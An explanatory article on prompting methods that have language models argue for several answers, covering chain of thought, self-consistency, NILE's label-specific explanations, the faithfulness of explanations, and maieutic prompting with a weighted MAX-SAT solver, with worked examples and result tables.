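# Prompting language models to argue for several answers: debate, maieutic prompting and related methods

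## What the methods ask a model to do

A large language model is a program that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Prompting methods are ways of wording a prompt, or chaining several together, so that the model answers questions more accurately or shows more of its working. Most of them have the model work towards a single answer. A smaller group has it write arguments for more than one possible answer, including wrong ones. A logic solver, a trained classifier, a second prompt, a vote or a judge then chooses between the answers.

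An option is one of the possible answers to a question. If the question is whether a statement is true, the options are "true" and "false". A supporting rationale is a written argument that an option is correct, and a refuting rationale is a written argument that it is wrong.

### One question, four instructions

The following question is invented, as are the instructions and replies below. Where should you keep a loaf of bread that you will finish within two days: (A) in the refrigerator, or (B) in a bread box on the counter? B is the better answer, because bread goes stale faster at refrigerator temperature and mould rarely grows within two days. But A is plausible, and many people would choose it.

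- Reason and then answer: "Think about the question step by step, then name the correct option." The model might write that cold speeds up staling, that mould needs longer than two days, and that the answer is therefore B.
- Answer and then explain: "Name the correct option, then explain your choice." The model writes "B" and adds that bread stays soft for longer at room temperature.
- Argue for every option: "Explain why A is correct" in one prompt and "Explain why B is correct" in another. The first reply points out that cold slows mould, the second that cold hastens staling. Neither reply settles the question.
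- Say which option is wrong and why: "Name the incorrect option and explain why it is wrong." The model writes that a refrigerator makes bread go stale sooner, so the incorrect option is A.

Arguing for a wrong option is a different task from arguing against it. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) illustrates the difference with the question of whether 1 is greater than 2. A method that requests support for both options requires the model to explain why 1 is greater than 2, which cannot be done honestly. An instruction to eliminate a wrong option requires a true explanation, such as why shoppers do not put grapes in their mouths before paying for them. Picking out wrong options is called process of elimination, and picking the correct option is called direct answer. In the paper's experiments, the opening instructions for the two strategies differed in one word,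 "correct" or "incorrect", yet every model tested did worse at elimination.

With true/false questions, refuting one answer is nearly the same as supporting the other, since any argument against "true" is also an argument for "false". Balepur and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their tests for this reason.

### Reasoning before the answer, explaining after it

The first instruction in the bread example produces a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before it gives its answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its intermediate steps, and the model followed the same format on a new question. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt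 gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it subtracted, added and arrived at 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the technique more than doubled the score of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time. The largest PaLM, a Google model, had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, because they wrote fluent but illogical chains.

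Wei and colleagues also tested whether the position of the reasoning matters. When they moved it after the answer, accuracy fell to about the level of prompting with no reasoning. A row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave the model the same room to compute, did not help either. The first result is to be expected, because a language model generates each word from the words before it, so reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes first.

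A text that follows the answer is a post-hoc explanation, and it makes no difference to the definition whether the model or the prompt fixed the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as formulas. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ the explanation. If the explanation comes first, the model draws

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z),$$

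and if the answer comes first, it draws

$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y).$$

The vertical bar means "given". An instruction to argue for every option uses the second half of the second line, but the model no longer chooses $y$. The prompt writer inserts each option in turn and collects one explanation for A and one for B. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) does this with "true" and "false", and describes it as having the model rationalise both labels post hoc. In these methods alone, the model writes each argument after the side has been fixed but before the final decision, so a later step can still use it.

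A chain of thought can include after-the-fact reasoning even when it comes before the answer. Sun notes that a coherent chain can still rationalise an answer the model was already heading towards.

### Many runs of one prompt

Anyone who wants more than one line of reasoning has a simpler course open than assigning sides. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, ran the same chain-of-thought prompt many times with some randomness switched on, discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent answer. If $a_i$ is the answer of run $i$ out of $m$ runs, the method returns

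$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

which is a majority vote in symbols. Their idea was that sound lines of reasoning, however different, tend to meet at the same answer, while mistakes scatter. With 40 runs per question PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each run by the probability the model assigned it, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model assigned its runs about equal probabilities. They conclude that the model's own probabilities did not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions, a result that bears on any method that involves weighing arguments.

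Self-consistency also means the rate at which repeated runs of one prompt agree. In experiments by Balepur and colleagues, repeated runs of GPT-3.5 reasoning towards the correct answer agreed on 97.6% of two-option commonsense questions. These experiments used low randomness when sampling, while Wang and colleagues used more. Still, when agreement is that high, a vote over repeated runs contains almost no case for the other option, so the model must be asked for one explicitly.

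### A task with three options

Several of the methods were first tested on natural language inference or make use of it. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs. They showed people a photo caption and asked them to write one caption that must also be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that must be false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", examples are "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). A model asked to argue for every option must therefore produce three arguments for each pair.

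People do not always agree on the label. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments for each of about 57,000 sentence pairs, and all five agreed for only 58% of the pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes a smiling costumed woman holding an umbrella, and the second describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella. Three people called the pair neutral, one called it entailment and one called it contradiction. Since someone sincerely chose each label, a rationale for a "wrong" label need not be nonsense.

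Jung and colleagues also use a small model trained on this task to check whether two of the main model's statements contradict each other.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be convincing without being the real reason for a model's prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction.

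The bread question shows how an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose a model tends to choose whichever option comes second. It answers B and explains that cold makes bread go stale. The explanation is true, and most readers would accept it, but it has nothing to do with why the model chose B. If the options are swapped so that the refrigerator is B, and the model chooses B again and explains that cold keeps mould away, the two answers together reveal the tendency. Reading the first explanation more carefully could not have revealed it, and Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly want human judgments of quality kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

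Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes a similar point about doctors who accept a system's diagnosis because of its explanation, and describes the explanations that language models give of themselves as "plausible by default".

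Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define because no one can observe a model's reasoning directly. Every test relies on indirect evidence, such as whether the explanation changes to match a change in the input. Sun considers validating these tests an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found and would prefer to grade explanations by how faithful they are. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that work on hallucination often uses "faithful" in a different sense, to describe output that sticks to the user's input.

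When a prompt tells a model which side to argue, the argument is not evidence of what the model would have answered without that instruction. Readers can instead ask whether the arguments influenced the decision that followed.

### Why request an argument for a wrong answer

One reason to ask a model to argue for several answers is that doing so can bring out knowledge that a single line of reasoning would miss. Jung and colleagues argue that a model which explains before it answers has to find an explanation that already discriminates between the options. When it has to consider each answer in turn, it often produces explanations that would not otherwise have appeared. They add that stating the answer first makes the explanation more specific, whereas models tend to give bland explanations without one. For example, when their model was asked whether war cannot have a tie and given the opening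 "True, because", it continued that in war there is always a victor and a loser. This explanation is false, but it is specific enough for a person or a program to test.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, are concerned instead that models trust their own answers too much. The usual ways of estimating a model's confidence examine only those answers, by counting how often an answer recurs or having the model rate it, so any bias towards its own output also affects the estimate. A good argument for a rival answer gives the model something to weigh against its first choice. They also argue that a justification that starts from a given answer does not follow the reasoning that led the model to its own.

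The remaining reason is that the judge can compare the arguments. In a debate with assigned answers, each debater defends a different option and a judge decides between them. The case for the refrigerator sounds fine on its own, since cold does slow mould. A judge who also reads the case for the bread box is led to ask whether mould or staling will spoil the loaf first within two days. The choice depends on that question, even if neither case mentions it.

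An obvious risk of these methods is that a fluent model can argue for practically anything. Li and colleagues show a model defending two ways to remove dog hair from a couch, one with a dry sponge and the other with a damp one. For the dry sponge, the model wrote that water might damage the upholstery. For the damp one, it wrote that moisture picks up hair better. Both texts begin by claiming that theirs is the most appropriate answer, both sound sensible, and the tone gives no sign that the dataset counts the dry sponge as correct. These options are close, and a defence of 1 being greater than 2 would be easier to see through, but help is most wanted when the options are close. If the later step cannot distinguish a good argument from a bad one, requesting an argument for the wrong answer only makes that answer more attractive.

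### Three design choices

Li and colleagues group their method with process of elimination, maieutic prompting and debate under the label "multiple-side rationale". The label is convenient but broad. Balepur and colleagues argue that process of elimination does not belong with maieutic prompting and debate, because it asks for an accurate reason why an option is wrong, not a defence of every option. Three design choices distinguish the methods better than the label does: who picks the side to be argued, whether the arguments are used to make the decision, and who or what decides.

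| Instruction | Who picks the side | Do the arguments feed into the decision? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason and then answer | The model, as it writes | They can, because they come first | The same model |
| Answer and then explain | The model, by answering | No | The same model, before it explains |
| Argue for every option | The prompt | Yes, if a later step uses them | A solver, classifier, second prompt, vote or judge |
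| Say which option is wrong and why | The model | They can, if they precede the choice | The same model |

Whether the model or the prompt chooses the side determines what an argument can reveal. When the model chooses, its bias towards its own answer also shapes the argument. Assigning the side in the prompt reduces that influence, but the text then no longer shows which answer the model would have chosen. Arguments that are fed into the decision can correct a mistake or cause one. A logic solver makes the decision from the relations between statements, so style doesn't affect it, whereas a human judge or a second call to the same model reads the prose and may be swayed by it.

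Methods called "debate" differ in whether the model is told which answer to defend. In assigned-answer debate, each debater is given an option to argue for. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model usually start with their own answers, read one another's and revise. If all the copies start with the same wrong answer, none of them argues for the right one.

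## NILE: one explanation for every label

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) used small networks to write an argument for each possible answer in natural language inference, before large prompted models made this easy. The name stands for Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations, where a label-specific explanation is a rationale supporting one label.

Kumar and Talukdar assigned sides by fine-tuning their models, whereas later methods do so by instruction. Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on general text and trains it further on examples of the task. The examples came from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds explanations to the sentence pairs of Bowman and colleagues, each a premise followed by a hypothesis. Crowd workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote why the label was right.

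### From a sentence pair to a label

The system works in three steps.

1. Three copies of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, learn to write explanations. Each copy has about 345 million parameters and trains on pairs with one label only, so one copy learns to explain entailment, another contradiction and another neutrality.
2. Given a new pair, all three copies write an explanation. The prompt does not name a side. A copy that has trained only on explanations of contradictions will write one for any pair.
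3. A classifier reads the explanations and gives each label a score. It is built on RoBERTa, a network of about 125 million parameters. The label with the highest score is the answer, and the text written for that label becomes the system's explanation.

In one pair from the paper, the premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is "A child is playing with a ball." The correct label is contradiction. The entailment copy generated "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction copy generated "A child cannot touch the propeller of a plane while playing with a ball." The neutral copy generated an explanation that reaching for the propeller does not mean the child is playing with a ball.

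The entailment text is false, so the classifier should not choose entailment. The neutral text is true, but it would also be true if the two sentences contradicted each other, so it gives no reason to choose neutral. The classifier should therefore give contradiction the highest score.

The classifier has to compare each explanation with the pair, because a true explanation can still fail to support its label. In another pair, the premise mentions two women embracing and the hypothesis mentions sisters hugging goodbye. The entailment copy generated "Sisters are women." That is true, but entailment would require the reverse, that the women are sisters.

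### Is explain-then-predict post-hoc in disguise?

Camburu and colleagues had already built a system called explain-then-predict. One network generates a single explanation from the pair, and a separate network predicts the label from that explanation alone. The explanation therefore looks faithful by construction.

Kumar and Talukdar object that the writing network must infer the correct label before it can produce the explanation for it. Human explanations for different labels also differ in wording, so the reading network only has to recognise the type of explanation. On this view, the writing network selects the label and the explanation together, and the reading network recovers that label, much as if the explanation had come after the answer.

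There is good evidence that an explanation's wording reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the human explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. They also found recurring templates, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs and "… implies …" for entailment. Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023), in *FLamE*, agree that an explainer that isn't given the label has to do the classification itself. In their tests, even the largest GPT-3 model struggled to write reasonable explanations without the label.

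The claim that the writer must infer the label first is weaker. In one e-SNLI pair, an adult holds a stick, and in the hypothesis an adult walks away empty-handed. The human explanation is that holding a stick implies using hands. A network that writes this has found the conflict between the sentences. It may have used that conflict to reach the label, or it may have settled on contradiction first and then written an explanation to match. The text is the same in both cases, so the argument shows that explain-then-predict can be post-hoc, not that it always is.

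Some explanations fit more than one label, so a reader who sees only the explanation cannot choose between them. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Such cases are rare in their data, which is why the reading network did so well. The objection therefore depends partly on how people wrote about these sentence pairs. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, quotes Camburu and colleagues as saying that the templates follow naturally from the task and the dataset and were not required when the explanations were collected.

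Kumar and Talukdar also cite *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, in which Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for inputs that would make a model contradict its own explanations, for instance by saying both that there is a dog in an image and that there is no dog in the same image. But the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that two inconsistent explanations may both be faithful, accurately reporting decisions that are themselves inconsistent.

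A classifier that sees only the explanation has nothing to check it against, so it will answer "contradiction" for any well-formed text about contradictions. NILE's classifier sees three candidate explanations and, in the main version, the sentence pair too. An experimenter can therefore test it by replacing an explanation with one that does not fit the pair and seeing whether the answer changes.

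### Three ways to score the explanations

Kumar and Talukdar tried three designs for the classifier. Let $t_E$, $t_C$ and $t_N$ be the explanations for entailment, contradiction and neutral, and $l_E$, $l_C$ and $l_N$ the corresponding label scores.

The Independent design applies the same scoring function to each explanation separately, $l_x = s(t_x)$, so an explanation affects only its own label's score. If the entailment copy writes "A dog is a cat", entailment gets a low score, but contradiction's score does not change.

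The Aggregate design uses that evidence. Each explanation gets a score $V_1$ for evidence in favour of its claim and a score $V_2$ for evidence against it, and the label scores are

$$l_E = \log\left(e^{V_1(t_E)} + e^{V_2(t_C)}\right), \quad l_C = \log\left(e^{V_1(t_C)} + e^{V_2(t_E)}\right), \quad l_N = V_1(t_N).$$

A bad argument for entailment now raises the score of contradiction, and vice versa. Neutral is scored separately, because a bad argument for it does not indicate which of the other two labels is right. This design can also work when an explanation is missing.

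The Append design joins all three explanations into one text and produces three scores from it. The classifier can compare the explanations freely or ignore any of them.

These differences matter most when the classifier also receives the sentence pair. With Append, it can then ignore every explanation and classify the pair directly. With Independent, ignoring the explanations would give all three labels the same score, because only the explanations differ between the scores. With Aggregate, it would, by the formulas, give entailment and contradiction the same score and neutral always a lower one. But neither Independent nor Aggregate forces the classifier to use the content of the explanations.

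### The shortcut through form, and a repair

An explanation has content (what it claims) and form (how it is worded). "A propeller is a type of ball" has the form of an entailment explanation. The classifier is supposed to judge whether the explanation is a valid reason in this case, but it can instead use the form to identify the label, then judge from the pair alone whether that label fits. If it does this for all three labels and picks the best fit, the explanations serve only as label names and their content doesn't affect the prediction.

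To stop the classifier from relying on an explanation's form, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which all the explanations had the same form. For an entailment pair, the classifier had to score the pair's own entailment explanation above two entailment explanations drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, so it had to use some connection between the explanation and the pair.

The connection could be shared subject matter rather than logic. A random explanation will usually be about other people and objects, so a classifier could reject it for mentioning bicycles when the pair is about a child and a plane. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their fix may leave other biases.

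### Accuracy, and what happens when the explanations change

Five people judged the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. The table gives label accuracy on the full test set and the number of correct explanations, averaged over the judges. For the last column, Kumar and Talukdar used the development set, a separate set of pairs, and replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair.

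| System | Label accuracy | Correct explanations out of 100 | Accuracy before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the pair, then attach the matching explanation | 91.49% | 81.4 | Not applicable |
| Explain-then-predict, rebuilt | 86.22% | 71.2 | Not tested |
| Explanations only, Independent | 84.13% | 72.0 | Not tested |
| Explanations only, Aggregate | 85.29% | 73.4 | Not tested |
| Explanations only, Append | 88.11% | 78.0 | Not tested |
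| Pair and explanations, Independent | 90.91% | 80.8 | 91.6% to 88.1% |
| Pair and explanations, Aggregate | 91.08% | 80.6 | 91.6% to 89.6% |
| Pair and explanations, Append | 91.12% | 80.4 | 91.7% to 88.5% |
| With the repair, Independent | 90.73% | 82.4 | 91.3% to 35.3% |
| With the repair, Aggregate | 90.91% | 81.4 | 91.2% to 31.6% |

The system in the top row chooses a label from the pair alone, so its explanations are post-hoc by design. Human raters judged them about as good as those of the repaired NILE, so the ratings did not distinguish a system that used its explanations from one that did not.

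Before the repair, swapping in irrelevant explanations lowered the accuracy of NILE's classifier by only two to four points, so it had mostly relied on the explanations' form. After the repair, the same swap lowered accuracy to about the level of random guessing among three labels. This is strong evidence that the repaired classifier depends on some match between pair and explanation, but the repair trained it to reject this kind of mismatch. A harder test would use explanations that mention the pair's people and objects but get the logic wrong.

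A more common test, erasing parts of the input, gave the opposite result. Given the explanations without the pair, the unrepaired versions still scored between 69.4% and 74.5%, while the repaired ones scored 46.1% and 40.7%. Explanations that suffice for the answer are usually considered more faithful, so the unrepaired versions would be judged more faithful on this test. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that faithfulness tests need to be designed for the particular task. When the explanations were erased instead, the Independent and Aggregate designs scored 33.8%, as their construction guarantees. Append still scored 91.2%, so its predictions hardly depended on the explanations.

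The repair lowered accuracy on unfamiliar text. On MultiNLI, which covers several genres of speech and writing, the repaired Independent design labelled 72.91% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.29% for the post-hoc system. Both did far better than the rebuilt explain-then-predict system, which labelled 56.11% correctly.

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, criticise NILE's generators for producing spurious explanations, since each must argue for its given label whether or not the facts support it. They trained a classifier on the most promising of NILE's three explanations for each pair, then tested it with a random one of the three. Accuracy fell from 91.46% to 85.58%. With explanations from their own generator, which does not see the label, accuracy fell only from 91.80% to 91.55%.

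They attribute the difference to false content. The wording could also explain some of it, since an explanation chosen at random from NILE's is often worded like one for a wrong label. Their system also selects its explanation with an ordinary classifier that has already predicted the label from the pair, so it is open to the complaint Kumar and Talukdar made about explain-then-predict.

### Larger models as explainers

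NILE's generators were small and their explanations often illogical, so the classifier might have relied more on the content of better explanations. Around the same time, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar design with T5, a Google model, along with three other ways of using explanations. None changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

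*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger writer, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, without fine-tuning it. Given a prompt with seven worked examples, GPT-NeoX wrote a rationale for every answer to a multiple-choice question, and a T5 model with 220 million parameters scored the answers. *PINTO* also trained the smaller model to be less confident when the rationale was hidden or 30% of its words were scrambled. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the smaller model reached 61.67% accuracy, against 58.68% without rationales and 57.60% for a version of NILE. Substituting rationales written for a different question with the same answer choices lowered accuracy by 2.62 points, nearly the whole gain from having rationales, so their content did contribute. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the gain was 3 points and the drop 1.55. On both tests, the model got most of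 its correct answers without needing a relevant rationale.

Zhou and colleagues later used GPT-3 for natural language inference. They fine-tuned it on 16 examples per label, had it write an explanation for each label, and passed the explanations to a larger RoBERTa classifier. The classifier scores each of the three labels given each of the three explanations, then picks the label with the highest single score. With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method reached 84.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, compared with 78.6% for the best system without explanations.

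In a sample of 20 pairs, only 45% of the explanations written for the correct label supported it logically, although 95% had the typical wording for that label. The classifier had gained almost six points from the explanations but barely used their content. When Zhou and colleagues replaced nouns and verbs at random, so that a sentence like "The man is smiling, not frowning" could become "The sailor is creating, not working", only 4.5% of its predictions changed. Swapping in explanations from other pairs with the same label changed 7.5% of predictions.

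Zhou and colleagues combined their classifier with one that read no explanations, which could account for part of this stability. The classifier could also use a different explanation when one had been altered, and it did so in 45.2% of the noun-and-verb cases. But when they left only the scrambled explanation, the share of changed predictions was still 4.5%. They conclude that wording typical of a label was essential to the predictions, but allow that the classifier may also have picked up other signals.

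## Maieutic prompting: arguing for true and for false

In maieutic prompting, which Jung and colleagues published in 2022, a language model generates arguments that a statement is true and that it is false, then generates arguments about those arguments. A logic solver looks for the answer that conflicts least with the results. The solver doesn't receive the wording of the arguments, whereas the classifiers in NILE and its successors could pick a label from the way an explanation was worded. The word "maieutic" refers to Socrates, who questioned people to bring out their implicit beliefs and discarded the ideas that led to contradictions.

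### Three faults in GPT-3's explanations

Jung and colleagues began by testing the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 100 questions from CSQA 2.0, a set of true/false questions about everyday knowledge. They had the model write an explanation followed by a verdict, then checked the logic by hand. The first version of their paper reports how often each of three faults occurred.

In 41% of cases, the explanation did not lead to the model's answer. For example, given the statement that smoke is not the source of fire, the model correctly explained that smoke is a result of fire. It then concluded that the statement was false, even though its explanation supports "true".

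In 33% of cases, the model gave the same verdict on a statement and its opposite. For example, it accepted both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero.

In 35% of cases, the model rejected its own explanation when asked whether it was true. For example, it denied that butterflies fly with three wings because they have four. When asked whether butterflies have four wings, it said this was false because they have two on each side of the body.

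The smoke example shows a weakness of self-consistency, which counts a correct explanation toward the wrong answer if the model attached the wrong verdict to it. Jung and colleagues wanted to use the information in such explanations, and in wrong explanations too, since a model's rejection of a bad argument for "true" is also informative.

At least one later model has also accepted both a statement and its negation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Meta's LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

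### Two openings for every statement

The method first gives the model the statement as a question and supplies the first words of the reply, which are "True, because" in one prompt and "False, because" in another. The model then completes each sentence. Jung and colleagues describe this as abductive explanation, which means reasoning backwards from a conclusion to something that would account for it.

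In one example, Jung and colleagues ask whether Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars. After "False, because", the model wrote that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek. They read this reply as making two claims, that Kirk is a character in Star Trek and that this fact is a reason to deny that he is part of Star Wars. The method gives the fact and the inference separate weights because either can be wrong when the other is right. In the smoke example, the fact was right but the inference from it was wrong. The claim that war always has a victor and a loser is false, though if it were true, it would establish that war cannot have a tie.

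### Testing a statement against its negation

An explanation can count as evidence only if it passes a test that Jung and colleagues call logical integrity. The model labels the explanation on its own as true or false, then labels its negation, which a program can produce by putting "It is wrong to say that" in front. The explanation passes if the two labels are opposite and fails otherwise. A passing explanation counts as integral and true if the model labels it true and its negation false, or as integral and false if the labels are reversed.

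The claim that one comes before zero would fail the test, since the model also accepted the opposite. If a model answered "true" to everything, none of its statements would pass, so the test screens out a habit of agreeing. Errors can still pass if the model is consistent about them. If it consistently accepts that Kirk flew with the Rebel Alliance and rejects the negation, that statement is integral and enters the calculation as good evidence.

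### Explaining the explanations

When an explanation fails the test, the model argues for and against that explanation, again prompted with "True, because" and "False, because", and the new explanations go through the same test. Jung and colleagues call the resulting structure a maieutic tree. The original question is the root, and each explanation is a child of the statement it argues about.

Jung and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether someone who travels far enough west from the west coast will reach the east coast. For "true", the model wrote that the Earth is round and that travelling long enough in any direction brings you back to where you started. This explanation passed, so the branch stopped there. For "false", it wrote that you cannot reach the east coast by going west. This explanation failed, so the model then explained why it might be true and why it might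 be false. The explanation for "true" passed, but the one for "false" failed, and the program removed that last branch because the tree had reached its maximum depth.

Stopping at integral statements saves a lot of computation, because a full tree with one explanation per side has two explanations at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third. In their experiments, Jung and colleagues also sampled several explanations for the same side to get a wider range, and they set the maximum depth to 2. After pruning, every branch ends in a statement on which the model's verdicts are stable.

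### From sentences to weighted clauses

The solver works on clauses, which are short logical claims with a weight attached. They come from two measurements of the model's probabilities.

The belief weight measures how firmly the model accepts an explanation $E$. Writing $\neg E$ for the negation, it is

$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{True} \mid E) - p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}{p(\text{True} \mid E) + p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}.$$

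Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek" and 0.1 for its negation. The weight is then $(0.9-0.1)/(0.9+0.1) = 0.8$. The integrity test has already produced both probabilities, so this step needs no further prompts. For a statement the model rejects, the formula usually gives a negative number. The clause is then "not $E$", and its natural weight is the absolute value of that number.

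The consistency weight measures how closely an explanation belongs to the side it was written for. For a question $Q$ and an answer $A$, it is

$$w_{E,Q,A} = \frac{p(E \mid Q, A)}{p(E \mid Q, A) + p(E \mid Q, \neg A)}.$$

If the sentence about Star Trek is three times as probable after "False, because" as after "True, because", the weight is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. A weight of 0.5 means the model was equally likely to write the sentence for either side. The weight measures what the model tends to write, and only indirectly measures logic. A sentence that typically follows "False, because" gets a high weight even if it refutes nothing. Wording can therefore affect the outcome through the weights, although the solver doesn't process the text.

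Each statement $E$ at the end of a branch adds a belief clause, either "$E$" or "not $E$". Each link in the tree adds an implication, which is "if $E$, then the statement above it" when the explanation $E$ was written for "true", and "if $E$, then not the statement above it" when it was written for "false".

The solver then labels every statement in the tree true or false, including the original question, so that the clauses that hold have the largest possible total weight:

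$$\max \sum_{c} w_c \cdot \mathbb{1}(c \text{ holds}).$$

Computer scientists call this problem weighted MAX-SAT, short for maximum satisfiability. An ordinary satisfiability solver checks whether all the clauses can be true at once. With contradictory explanations they usually cannot, so a weighted MAX-SAT solver minimizes the total weight of the clauses left unsatisfied.

In logic, an implication holds whenever its "if" part is false, and the method uses this rule. In the question about war, the argument that there is always a victor and a loser was linked to "true" with the full weight of 1.00. When the model had to argue against that argument, it wrote that the loser can be unclear, and this objection passed the integrity test. The solver marked the objection as true and the original argument as false. The link still held, but it no longer gave a reason to answer "true", and the solver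 concluded that war can have a tie.

### Captain Kirk in numbers

The following example extends the question about Kirk with an invented argument for "true" and invented weights. Let $Q$ be "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars". The model writes $F$, "he is a character in Star Trek", for "false", and $T$, "he commands a starship", for "true". Both pass the integrity test, which leaves four clauses:

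- $F$, with weight 0.8
- if $F$, then not $Q$, with weight 0.75
- $T$, with weight 0.6
- if $T$, then $Q$, with weight 0.55

There are eight ways to label the three statements.

| $Q$ | $F$ | $T$ | Clauses that hold | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | true | $F$; $F \to \neg Q$; $T$ | 2.15 |
| false | true | false | $F$; $F \to \neg Q$; $T \to Q$ | 2.10 |
| true | true | true | $F$; $T$; $T \to Q$ | 1.95 |
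| true | false | true | $F \to \neg Q$; $T$; $T \to Q$ | 1.90 |
| false | false | true | $F \to \neg Q$; $T$ | 1.35 |
| true | true | false | $F$; $T \to Q$ | 1.35 |
| false | false | false | $F \to \neg Q$; $T \to Q$ | 1.30 |
| true | false | false | $F \to \neg Q$; $T \to Q$ | 1.30 |

The best labelling makes $Q$ false and scores 2.15, while the best labelling with $Q$ true scores 1.95. The solver keeps the statement that Kirk commands a starship and drops the inference from it to Star Wars. This is correct, because the argument for "true" starts from a fact and draws the wrong conclusion.

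The four clauses have a total weight of 2.70. To answer "false", the solver has to violate the weaker clause in the argument for "true", which loses 0.55 of that weight. To answer "true", it has to violate the weaker clause in the argument for "false", which loses 0.75. An argument this simple therefore counts only as much as its weaker clause.

The diagnosis is sensitive to the weights, however. If the link from the starship to Star Wars weighed 0.7 instead of 0.55, the solver would still answer "false", but it would do so by marking the statement that Kirk commands a starship as false. The solver chooses which statements to mark as false by giving up the least total weight, so some of those statements may be true.

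The weights of separate arguments for the same side also add up, so three explanations for "true" with a weight of 0.3 each would outweigh one explanation for "false" with a weight of 0.75. If the three explanations paraphrase one idea, that idea is counted three times.

### A second model as verifier

The consistency weight depends only on an explanation and the statement directly above it, so it does not reflect contradictions between an argument for "true" and an argument for "false" in another branch. Jung and colleagues therefore added a small natural language inference model, which they call a verifier, to the main version of the method. They run it on every pair of statements in the tree. If one statement entails another, the solver receives the clause "if the first, then the second", and if one contradicts another, it receives "if the first, then not the second".

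These clauses replace the ones built from the model's own likelihoods, and each has a weight of 1. Jung and colleagues also tried weighting them by the verifier's confidence, but the fixed weight worked better.

Suppose the verifier finds that being a character in Star Trek contradicts being part of Star Wars, and that commanding a starship is unrelated to it. The argument for "true" then loses its link to the question. Three clauses remain, with a total weight of 2.40, and all of them hold if $Q$ is false. If $Q$ is true, the best total is 1.60. The gap grows from 0.20 to 0.80 because the verifier removes a link that the prompt forced the model to supply.

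### How well it worked

Jung and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 on three sets of true/false questions. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 test common sense, and CREAK mixes common sense with obscure facts, for instance whether Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick. The prompting methods in the table all used the same version of GPT-3 and the same six worked examples. In generated knowledge prompting, the model writes down relevant facts before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the development sets.

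| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Generated knowledge prompting | 61.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

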